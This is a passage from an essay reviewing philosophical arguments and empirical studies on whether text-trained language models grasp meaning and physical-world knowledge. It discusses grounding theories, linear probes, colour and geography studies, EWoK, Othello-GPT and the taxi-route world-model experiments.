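Real programs do contain some clues to their meaning, as Bender and Koller acknowledged. Programmers write tests that include assertions, such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`. If the asserted statement is false, the program stops with an error, so programmers mostly assert things that are true. A learner that read enough of these might work out that `x = 3` gives x the value 3. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) investigated whether such clues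 could ever be enough to learn meaning.

In their mathematical model, an expression *e* has a value, written ⟦*e* | κ⟧, in a context κ, which is the text around it. An assertion query asks whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner can make any such query and always gets a true answer. No real collection of text provides this much help, so a proof that the learner fails is more significant and a proof that it succeeds is less so.

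To emulate the meaning of a language, the learner needs two programs. The first, μ, turns each expression into a representation, and it may make a finite number of queries along the way. The second, δ, can make no queries. It receives two representations and a context, and it has to decide whether the two expressions have the same value there:

⟦*e* | κ⟧ = ⟦*e*′ | κ⟧ if and only if δ(μ(*e*), μ(*e*′) | κ) answers yes.

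The learner has to be right about every pair of valid expressions in every context. It only has to sort expressions as someone who understood them would, and it doesn't need to know what numbers are or that they exist.

Merrill and colleagues proved that this is possible whenever each expression has the same value everywhere it can occur, as in arithmetic without variables. They call this property strong transparency. To represent 2+6, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, starting with 0, 1, 2 and so on, and checks whether each one equals 2+6. The first match is 8, the ninth string, so it represents 2+6 as 9. It likewise represents 4+4 as 9 and 3+4 as 8. δ then only has to check whether two numbers are the same. The search always ends because an expression matches itself if no earlier string does, and the answer holds in every context because the values never change.

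Variables remove that guarantee. The expression x + 6 equals 8 in `x = 2; x + 6` but 11 in `x = 5; x + 6`, so no single number can represent it. The learner could still succeed, because the first program could return a recipe, "find the value that the context gives to x and add 6", for the second to apply. The learner has a serious problem only if the right recipe depends on a fact about the language that no finite number of queries can establish.

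The proof of impossibility uses a family of languages that differ only in a secret number M, which can be any whole number or infinity. In a slightly simplified version, each program sets x to some number and then prints either the value of x < M or the word True. Suppose the learner asks whether these two expressions have the same value when x is 1, when it is 1,000 and when it is 1,000,000, and the answer is yes each time. These answers fit an infinite M, where the two expressions always have the same value, but they also fit an M of 1,000,001, where the expressions differ once x reaches 1,000,001. So μ returns the same representations for both languages, and δ gives the same verdict about x = 1,000,001, which is wrong for one of them. Extra queries don't help, because a larger finite M would fit those answers too. So no pair of programs can emulate every language in the family, which means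 that emulation is uncomputable here.

The proof is convincing, but it seems to show more about finite evidence than about text. A learner who could run the programs and watch what they print would still see only finitely many results, so it could not tell a huge M from an infinite one either. The standard is also severe, since one wrong verdict about one enormous number counts as failure. Merrill and colleagues mention in a footnote that the difficulty largely disappears if x has an upper limit. With a limit of a million, the learner can learn all it needs about M in around 20 queries by repeatedly halving the range.

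They say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect English to be harder than code. One reason is that what a word such as "that" refers to can depend on the world outside the text, which their model leaves out. This seems right. In the message about Mum's dinner, for example, no amount of reading could reveal who "Mum" is. But people don't recover each other's meanings perfectly in every context either, so failing to do so can't be what separates a language model from someone who understands English.

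### Entailment from an ideal model

Merrill reached a more hopeful result in 2022 with Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen. It concerns entailment: one sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Mum caught the last train" entails "Mum caught a train". They assumed that writers behave as the philosopher Paul Grice thought cooperative speakers do, saying what is true and weighing how much a sentence tells the reader against the effort of producing it. They also assumed an ideal language model, one that has learned the exact probability of every text such writers would produce. Under these assumptions, they proved that sentence *x* entails sentence *y* exactly when

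*p*(*x*, then *y*) / *p*(*x*, then stop) = *p*(*y*, then *y*) / *p*(*y*, then stop).

Each side compares the chance that the writer goes on to *y* with the chance that the writer stops. After "Mum caught the last train", the sentence "Mum caught a train" adds no information, so a writer who dislikes wasted words is as reluctant to add it as to write "Mum caught a train" twice. After "Mum left the house", it would add information, and the left side would be larger. We could then use the probabilities of texts to work out which sentences follow from which, and that is part of meaning on most accounts.

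Neither assumption is true of actual models and writers, so Merrill and another group of colleagues tried the test on existing language models in 2024. It distinguished entailment from other relations better than chance on many sets of sentences, but entailed sentences were relatively more likely to follow, whereas the theory predicted they would be less likely. The researchers suggested that the theory had overlooked how much people repeat themselves, especially when explaining things. So the models' probabilities did carry information about entailment, but not for the reason the proof gave.

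### Meaning as a place in a network

Bender and Koller's definition requires meaning to involve something outside language. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected this in a 2022 paper, *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They argued that much of a concept's meaning lies in its conceptual role, the way it relates to a person's other concepts. The concept of a station, for instance, is connected to trains, tickets, waiting and being late. A language model's internal states might be related in similar ways. Piantadosi and Hill thought the way to find out was to examine those states, since knowing that the model learned only from text would not answer the question.

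Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, illustrates the idea with the bishop in chess. A bishop is the piece that moves and captures diagonally, and a player who knows the rules knows everything about what it means without having encountered anything in the world that it refers to. The same is plausible for words such as "and" and "or", as Coelho Mollo and Millière accept, but much less plausible for "coconut".

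But one network of relations can fit more than one world. On a mirror image of the earth, people would use the word "left" for what we call right. Their hearts would be on the side they call left, and their British drivers would keep to that side, so all their books would match ours word for word. Training on their library would produce the same model as training on ours, so nothing in its network of words could make its "left" refer to our left rather than theirs.

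Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that there are indefinitely many coherent networks of representations, and that something must connect at least part of a network to the world to make it the right one for us. They cite the mathematician Max Newman, who observed in 1928 that if a collection has enough members, it is trivially easy to find relations among them with any given structure. This is a strong objection to the idea that conceptual role fixes what words refer to. It does much less to show that a model with the right network would be ignorant. Such a model could answer correctly that the heart is on the left, and one person pointing to one side of a room would be enough to tell the two worlds apart.

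### Contact at second hand

Lyre agrees that roles account for only part of meaning. He divides grounding into three kinds, each a matter of degree. Functional grounding comes from roles, social grounding from taking part in a community's use of language, and causal grounding from contact with the things themselves. He thinks language models have a decent amount of functional grounding and a little social grounding. He argues that their causal grounding is indirect, because they learned from text written by people who had seen trains and bears.

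People rely on indirect contact too. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium, but when they worry about it, their worry is still about uranium. They heard of it from teachers and journalists, who may have heard of it from others, and somewhere along the chain somebody handled the metal. A language model could be another link in such a chain.

Lyre imagines a man called Papageno, who grows up in a bare room with no direct contact with the outside world. He has books and newspapers without pictures, a radio and a telephone. Lyre thinks his situation is essentially that of a language model, and it would be odd to say that he understands nothing he reads. Lyre then gives him pictures and television, then the ability to see the world directly, and finally a body that can act in it. Lyre sees no step at which Papageno suddenly becomes grounded.

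However, the comparison makes the language model's position look better than it is. Papageno stands on a floor, gets hungry and can drop a book, so he has experienced weight, wanting and falling before he opens a newspaper. People who learn about uranium also know from experience what "heavy" and "ill" mean, and the chain of testimony builds on that.

Harnad (2024) makes a similar complaint in *Language Writ Large*, arguing that learning words from other words depends on having already learned some words through the senses. While preparing a talk on whether language models understand, he told ChatGPT that his answer would be "no, but". The talk would also ask how the models perform so remarkably if they don't understand. One of his suggestions was that language used on such a vast scale may come to resemble the world it describes, which brings him closer to Lyre than one would expect from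 his "no".

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that the problem is a lack of senses. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. Its representation of a football would include how the ball looks and sounds and how it feels to kick. But the network would still have learned only from recordings of other people's contact with the world, much as a language model has. They conclude that linking words to sensory data just links one set of representations to another, and that the link from either set to the world still needs explaining. They concede that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does.

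### Giving internal states a function

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on theories of how states of an animal's brain come to be about things to explain what could provide that link. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the peer-reviewed version of their paper, states two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world through some chain of causes, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

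The second condition accounts for mistakes. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it. Certain cells in a frog's eye fire when a fly passes, and sometimes they fire at a pellet. Firing at a pellet is an error because frogs have these cells only because the cells helped their ancestors catch flies. Since the firing can be mistaken in this way, there is a case for saying that it represents flies.

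Text-only models satisfy the first condition through the people who wrote the text. The second is harder to satisfy, because success at predicting tokens depends only on which token comes next. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore place most weight on later training with human feedback, where raters judge answers partly by whether they are true. Internal states that help produce true answers survive this training because of the information they carry, so they acquire the function of carrying it. In a 2026 summary, they add more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough, as when a model trained on the moves of a board game learns to track the board.

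*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2023), a published reply that went online in May 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023, attacks the selection step. Cojocariu argues that theories of this kind became credible through cases of animals without language. A frog that snaps at pellets goes hungry, whereas a language model's answers succeed or fail by satisfying human raters, so in his view the model's connection to the world is merely derived from theirs. He believes that real grounding begins in an organism's own encounters with things that matter to it, and that words attach to those encounters later. This is similar to Dreyfus's view of needs and involvement.

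Borrowing does not obviously disqualify a model, since a dog that learns from its owner's praise also depends on someone else's judgement. A narrower objection seems stronger. Raters reward what they believe to be true, so if they share a mistake, training will favour it. This suggests that the function of the model's states is to track what raters will accept. In some areas, developers avoid this problem by rewarding a model when its program passes a test or its arithmetic is correct, so the reward does not depend on a rater's opinion. However, most of what people talk about cannot be checked automatically in this way.

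Commenting on the 2026 summary, Wojciech Kryszak raised a different worry, which is that the same reasoning seems to apply to a PID controller, the sort of device that keeps an oven at a set temperature. Engineers tune its internal states because those states guide successful behaviour, so if that is enough to give a state content, the controller's states have content too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could probably accept this, because they say that having states with content does not imply having a mind or understanding language. That makes their conclusion easier to defend, but less informative about whether chatbots understand. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, likewise claims only that language models may have a derivative kind of reference, which they get through language.

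### What reasoning leaves open

Whether a text-only model's word "station" is about stations depends on which theory of meaning is correct. Two people could agree on everything a model writes and every number inside it, and still disagree on this. Cojocariu claims that no one could use a test in language to distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of words. If he is right, a model could lack grounding without its writing ever showing it, so a lack of grounding is no reason to expect the writing to ignore context.

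The arguments do establish that text alone isn't enough to distinguish our world from its mirror image, or to learn facts that nobody has written down, such as where Mum is this evening. These gaps are much smaller than the one premise 2 needs. Most of what the octopus lacked when the bear attacked was ordinary information: that sticks are rigid, that a sharp point does more damage than a blunt end, and that bears are stronger than people. People have written all of this down many times. We need experiments to find out how much of it a model learns from their writing and how reliably the model uses what it learns.

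## What do text-trained models know about the physical world?

Asking a model questions is the easiest way to test what it knows, but a correct answer may only repeat a sentence from the training data. A model that correctly answers that Lyon is south of Paris might be unable to place either city relative to Madrid. Researchers therefore also look for knowledge inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token at each of its layers, the successive stages of the calculation. Unlike the weights, activations change with the text.

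### How a probe works

A probe is a small model that people train to read a property, such as a city's latitude, from a larger model's activations. Suppose researchers have a long list of places with known latitudes. They give each name to the language model and record the activations for the name's last token at one layer, perhaps 4,096 numbers. The simplest kind of probe, a linear one, multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds up the results:

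predicted latitude = *b* + *c*₁*a*₁ + *c*₂*a*₂ + … + *c*₄₀₉₆*a*₄₀₉₆

Here the *a*s are the activations, and training the probe means finding values of *b* and the *c*s that bring the predictions close to the true latitudes for most of the list. The language model's own weights do not change. The researchers then test the probe on the places they held back, usually with a score called R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

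A perfect probe scores 1, one that does only as well as guessing the average scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

A probe's score is hard to interpret because the probe itself learns. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that could score well by memorising that the activations for "walk" go with the label "verb", even if the language model had learned nothing about grammar. Researchers had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

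To measure the probe's own contribution, Hewitt and Liang gave every word a random part of speech, so that "walk" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. They called this a control task and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that does well on both is good at memorising, so its success on the real task is weak evidence about the language model. On parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason researchers often prefer them. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) uses a control task for locations, made by shuffling the correct answers among the items.

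A weakness of control tasks is that the language model contributes to the score, although the method assumes that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. A probe can learn an arbitrary label for "walk" only if the model's activations identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached about 94% on real parts of speech and 74% on random ones, even though other tests suggested that it was highly selective.

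Even when a highly selective probe finds information in a model, it doesn't show whether the model uses it. Similarly, a person's accent reveals where they grew up, but they don't use it to find their way around. To test for use, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's output changes.

### The colours of words

Colour is a good test of what text can teach, because sighted people learn it by looking. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models that were trained only on text and are small by current standards. Their colour data came from a survey in which 51 Americans named 330 colour samples, and they kept the 18 most common terms. Each sample has a position in a space called CIELAB, whose three coordinates measure lightness, red to green, and blue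 to yellow. Distances in this space roughly match how different two colours look to people.

The researchers put each colour word into hundreds of sentences such as "the skirt is red" and averaged the activations. They then compared the models with human vision, as represented by the CIELAB colour space, in two ways. First, they ranked the pairs of the 18 words by their similarity in the model and by the similarity of their colours in CIELAB, and compared the two rankings. BERT scored up to 0.24, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. That is low but significantly above zero, and the relation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. Second, they trained a linear probe to predict a colour sample's CIELAB coordinates from the activations for its names. The probe explained far more of the variation with the real coordinates than with shuffled ones, and the difference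 was as high as 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA.

Much simpler methods did nearly as well. When Abdou and colleagues replaced the activations with counts of which words appear within one to three words of each colour term, the difference was still 0.70 to 0.72. FastText, a technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, reached 0.72, and its score of 0.23 on the ranking test was almost the same as BERT's. The researchers describe the language models as markedly better than simple counting, but the gap on the probe test is only a few hundredths. Most of the colour information their probe recovered seems to be available from which words occur together.

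They also tested what kind of text helps. Colour words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched human vision less well, while words that describe many different things matched it better. Colour words that appeared more often in sentences like "the banana is yellow" showed no advantage, although Merrill and colleagues had suggested that such direct assertions might give a learner indirect access to meaning. In preliminary tests, two models trained on both pictures and text gave much the same results as the text-only ones.

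### Places and dates in Llama-2

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) applied linear probes on a much larger scale to Llama-2, a family of models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Meta trained these models on two trillion tokens of text. The paper's six datasets covered places in the world (39,585 of them), the United States and New York City, the death years of historical figures across 3,000 years, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the dates of *New York Times* headlines.

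For the largest model, the probes scored an R² of 0.91 on world places, 0.86 on American places, 0.84 on historical figures, 0.89 on songs, films and books, and 0.75 on headlines. They scored only 0.36 on places in New York City, probably because few people write about most of its schools and bus depots. Accuracy rose with model size, and it also rose through the first half of a model's layers before levelling off. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made little difference.

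Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could reach an R² of 0.91 even if the model encoded only which country each place is in. The probe could learn a typical latitude and longitude for each country and put every place near the middle of its own, so the geography would come from the probe rather than the model. They therefore trained probes without any places from a given country, then used them to locate that country's places. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing would give 0.5. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 when the country was in the probe's training data to 0.16 when it was missing. The predictions tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance, which the researchers called weak evidence that the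 model had learned more than country membership.

They also tested whether the model uses the information the probes found. They looked for single neurons that respond to place or date much as the probes do. In the 7-billion-weight model, one neuron's activity followed the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and its author, followed by the words "was written in 19", and set that neuron to various values. For a famous song, film and book, this alone could change the decade the model predicted. When they switched off a neuron that responded to location, one of the predictions that worsened most was "Europe" after a phrase about Mount Etna being among the tallest active volcanoes there.

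These interventions are better evidence than decoding that the model uses the information, but they cover only a few neurons in the smallest of the three models. Gurnee and Tegmark say they have found ingredients of a world model, meaning an internal representation of how things are arranged and how they change. They only conjecture that the model uses these ingredients to reason about the world.

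### How much word associations can explain

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well the same probes work without a language model. He used fastText and two similar techniques, GloVe and Word2Vec, which also give each word a fixed vector. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name, without processing the name in context, and ran Gurnee and Tegmark's test on their lists of world places and historical figures.

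These averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 and 0.79 to 0.84 for the Llama-2 models. So even the crudest use of word associations recovers more than half of the published accuracy. The relevant associations can be mundane and don't have to include explicit longitudes. The GloVe vectors for the names of eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for western places are closer to those for "ucla" and "purdue", both American universities.

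Averaged vectors also can't tell apart two places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore tried Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with. He compared it with Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, two models trained on text alone. The table shows the results for the places and people that have such a vector.

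| What the probe reads | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

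The fixed vectors match Pythia's R² on places and come very close to Llama-2's on dates. But their typical distance error on places is over three times that of Llama-2. The comparison also favours the vectors in some ways. Each Wikipedia vector is already tied to a particular Springfield, whereas the language model has to infer which one the name refers to. The vectors and the list of places also both come from Wikipedia.

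The two measures differ because R² depends mostly on getting the country right. Barenholtz calculated that knowing only each place's country, and always guessing the average position of that country's places, would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Knowing only each person's century would give an almost perfect score for year of death. Within a country, the Llama-2 probe's predicted latitudes correlated only weakly with the true ones, at 0.35, and within a century no representation ordered people in any useful way. He then held out whole continents, which is a harsher test than holding out single countries because it removes the neighbouring countries too. Every representation, including those from both language models, did worse than guessing the average.

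So Gurnee and Tegmark's high scores are much weaker evidence of a map than they appear. But one of Barenholtz's analyses suggests that Llama-2 holds more geography than the ordinary probe reveals. After he removed from its activations everything that a linear method could predict from the country, a new probe could no longer recover absolute coordinates, but it ordered places within countries better than before, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what the GloVe vectors carried beyond the country, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Some of the model's knowledge of where towns lie within a country therefore goes beyond what a linear method could find in the averaged word vectors, although richer associations might account for it.

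Barenholtz claims only that successful decoding cannot establish that language models have internal models of the world, not that they lack them. His comparison does not cover experiments that change a model's activations, such as those with the date neuron, and the largest language model he tested had 7 billion weights.

For premise 2, the claim that code ignores broad context, the dispute matters less than how imprecise the knowledge is. A system that has learned only which words go with France can still respond differently to Lyon than to Lima, so it is not ignoring where they are. But an error of 758 km, roughly the distance from London to Zurich, is too large for tasks that need a precise location. Some of that error probably comes from the probe, though, and the model may do better when asked directly where a city is.

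### Smell, touch and movement

People write a lot about cities and dates, but much less about what it is like to bite into something or which muscles they use to kick a ball, so we might expect a text-only model to know less about sensation and movement. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 4,442 words, using two existing surveys in which thousands of people had rated words on 18 features. Seven of the features, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine, do not mention a particular sense or body part. Six concern the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concern movements of body parts such as the hands or torso.

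Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions to four models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text alone in their main training, while OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images. For each feature, the researchers compared how closely a model's ratings agreed with those of individual people with how closely people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of features for which they found no credible evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

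| Model | Main training | No particular sense or body part (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Neither text-only model reached the human level on any sensory or movement feature, and some of the gaps were very large. On smell, PaLM's average agreement with a person was almost five standard deviations below the average agreement between two people, and GPT-3.5's was more than two below.

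Xu and colleagues also combined all the features in each group to compare which words the models and people treated as similar. For the two OpenAI models, the correlation with people was only about 0.02 lower for sensory features than for features that involve no particular sense, but about 0.21 lower for movement features. For the two Google models, both gaps were a little over 0.2. The researchers suggest that people rarely describe their movements in words, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

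Training on images may have helped. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features that people's ratings link most closely with vision, such as imageability and touch, and the strength of that link accounted for about 70% of the variation in its gains across features. In the same comparison between Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26%. This is only suggestive, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. For example, GPT-4 also came much closer than GPT-3.5 to the human level on taste, which has almost no link with vision in people's ratings. Larger size or more text could explain that gain better than training on images.

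The task also limits the conclusion. A model can misjudge the torso's role in "flower" and still know that a person has to bend down to pick a flower. The study shows that these models, all now old, poorly reproduced people's reports of bodily experience, which is a narrower failing than ignorance of the physical world.

### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind, like text-trained models, have to learn about colour without seeing it. The philosopher John Locke thought they could never properly understand it, and many people still find this obvious. The psychologist Marina Bedny and her colleagues at Johns Hopkins University have tested the idea with adults blind from birth.

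In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Judy Kim, Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted people what colour various things are and why. The blind participants were less likely to answer that a banana is yellow or a stop sign red. But both groups expected two bananas to share a colour because that is how bananas grow, and two stop signs to share one because drivers need to recognise them. Both thought two cars were less likely to match. The two groups also reasoned in similar ways about invented objects, which nobody could have described to them before. Abdou and colleagues cite other work in which people blind from birth showed a striking understanding of which colours are similar.

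An earlier study by Kim, Bedny and a colleague, *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), found that blind and sighted people largely agreed about animals' size, shape and skin texture but not about their colour. If blind people had mainly memorised descriptions, they should have done best on colour, which sighted people found easiest to put into words. They seemed instead to infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

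These studies show that a learner can acquire structured, useful knowledge of colour without ever seeing it. A language model's lack of eyes therefore doesn't prove that it knows nothing about colour, which weakens any version of the argument that infers a lack of knowledge from a lack of senses alone.

But the studies cannot show that text alone is enough. The blind participants could peel a banana and feel that it was ripe. They had crossed roads, asked questions and wanted things, and they could draw on all of this when they worked out why stop signs need to match. A text-only model has had none of it. It also learns from far more language than any person, since Xu and colleagues put the text used to train GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-3.5, at the equivalent of 20,000 years of human reading. It has probably met "yellow banana" so often that its correct answer need not depend on any understanding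 of fruit. A model and a blind person who give the same answer may have reached it in very different ways, and they could part company on a question about something new. (Whether either of them means the same by "yellow" as a sighted person depends on the theories of meaning discussed earlier.)

### Everyday physics in two sentences

Knowing the colour of a banana is of limited use unless a model can apply such facts to a particular situation. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) tests this with pairs of very simple sentences. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali and Ali turns left, so the piano is on his right. In the matching version, Ali turns right, so the piano is on his left. Neither version states how turning affects the position of things relative to Ali, so the model has to supply that fact itself.

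The test measures the probability a model assigns to each ending after each beginning. A model gets the full point for an item if "the piano is right of Ali" is more probable after the left turn than after the right turn, and "the piano is left of Ali" is more probable after the right turn. Getting only one comparison right earns half a point. Favoring one ending regardless of the beginning doesn't raise the score, and guessing averages 0.5. The full set has 4,374 items in 11 areas, ranging from social relations to whether someone could fold or pour a given material.

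Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 openly available text-only language models with 1.3 billion to 70 billion weights. The best, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored 0.80, while people averaged 0.95. The models did best on social interactions, such as the difference between helping and hindering, with an average of 0.86. They did worst on spatial relations, such as the one between Ali and the piano, where they averaged 0.62 and the best model reached 0.75, compared with 0.96 for people. This fits the idea that text teaches more about things people discuss than about things they can see for themselves. One exception was phi-1.5, among the smallest models, which beat people on how objects move. Many people also wrongly accepted that a bakery to the north of someone would be to the south after that person turned around.

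Simple word associations fail this test. When the researchers added up fixed Word2Vec vectors for the words in each sentence and chose the closest match, the score was only 0.39, below chance. The right and wrong combinations use nearly the same words, so knowing which words tend to appear together helps little. Falcon must therefore have reached 0.80 through more than the kind of averaging that worked so well on place names, though it may still have used a more elaborate pattern in text.

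These scores come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to leading systems in 2026, most of which have also learned from images. Nearly all the models did worse when the researchers asked them directly to rate or choose the sentences than when they compared probabilities, so a wrong answer does not always mean the model lacks the knowledge.

Premise 2 is too strong for these models, because they often supplied a fact about the world that the text left out. But they also missed facts that almost anyone would know. Their scores changed, by as much as 0.07 for two of them, when the researchers swapped names, objects and places that should have made no difference. A person who understands what happens when Ali turns left would expect the same when Chao does.

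## Do models hold a coherent picture of the world or a set of associations?

A visitor to Manhattan could memorise directions for a hundred trips without knowing how the trips fit together, while another visitor could have a map in mind. If both make those trips perfectly, they are equally accurate, because accuracy is the share of answers that are right. The difference appears only when roadworks close a street. The second visitor's knowledge is coherent, meaning that every answer comes from one consistent picture, so their answer about what lies beyond a corner doesn't depend on how they got there.

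High accuracy can be weak evidence that a model has a coherent picture of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are hardly ever full. It would score almost perfectly on a test that counts legal moves.

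### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs across the board, so random guesses are often illegal. A disc may also have changed colour several times since a player put it down.

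Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games made of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "D3", with one token for each of the 60 squares that are empty at the start. The network received no rules or picture of the board, and nothing in its input indicated that D3 is next to D4. On games outside its training data, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a version on data that left out one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so memorisation cannot explain the result.

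They then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. A small neural network used as a probe got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% when probing an untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works well if it classifies pieces as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. This makes sense because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, and the rules are the same for both. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, puts the linear probe's accuracy at over 99%.

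Even if a probe can decode the board from the network's activations, the network might not use that board to predict moves. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the activations partway through the calculation until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black, but kept the list of moves the same. If the network uses the board in its activations to predict the next move, it should now predict moves that are legal on the changed board.

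They tried this on 1,000 positions that could arise in a real game and 1,000 that could not. For each position, they took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board and counted the mismatches. Predictions from the unaltered activations averaged about 2.6 or 2.7 errors per position. After the intervention, the averages fell to 0.12 for the possible positions and 0.06 for the impossible ones. The result for the impossible positions is more impressive because no sequence of legal moves could have led to those boards.

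A network trained only on sequences of symbols can therefore form an internal representation of what the sequences are about, and use it. For this one small world, at least, text-like training produced more than associations between tokens.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained on directions learns a consistent street map. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way stretches of street, and took start and end points from real taxi rides. For each ride, they generated a route and wrote it as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They built one training set from the shortest routes, a second from the shortest routes after randomly varying street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering.

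The networks looked excellent by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal. Given a new start and destination, they produced a legal route at least 96% of the time. Of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes, 97% were the shortest possible. A linear probe could recover the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

The researchers then tested coherence directly. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and are going to the same hotel, the same onward routes are open to both, so a system with a single map should accept the same onward routes for both. A network counted as accepting a route if it gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. The network trained on shortest routes passed this test only about 10% of the time. The one trained on random wandering passed about half the time, though it was almost perfect at telling different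 situations apart.

To make the problem visible, the researchers sampled routes from the network trained on random wandering and had a program draw the streets those routes would need, using real streets wherever it could. The resulting map had streets that head in impossible directions, such as one labelled north-west that runs east, and others that would need flyovers to cross the streets below. The researchers then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were more than occasional random slips.

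Finally, they introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal turn picked at random. They always left a legal way to reach the destination. The table shows how often the network completed a legal route.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
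| Shortest, with imitated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of rides would include one. Roughly a third of rides failed, so it seems that a single detour was usually enough to make the network fail, even though it had been finding perfect routes until then.

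The impossible map and the worst detour results come from different networks. The map with flyovers comes from the network trained on random wandering, which handled detours very well. An implied map can evidently be absurd in places and still be good enough for most practical purposes. The poor detour results of the networks trained only on efficient routes are better evidence of a serious defect.

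Later work suggests that part of the problem was the networks' design. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) used 48-layer networks on the same task, compared with 12 layers in the smaller of the original designs, and found that the extra depth brought substantial gains. Tracking a position requires many successive updates, and a deeper network can make more of them. The researchers also kept test trips close in length to training trips, because a network with a sound map may still produce an impossible route through poor planning.

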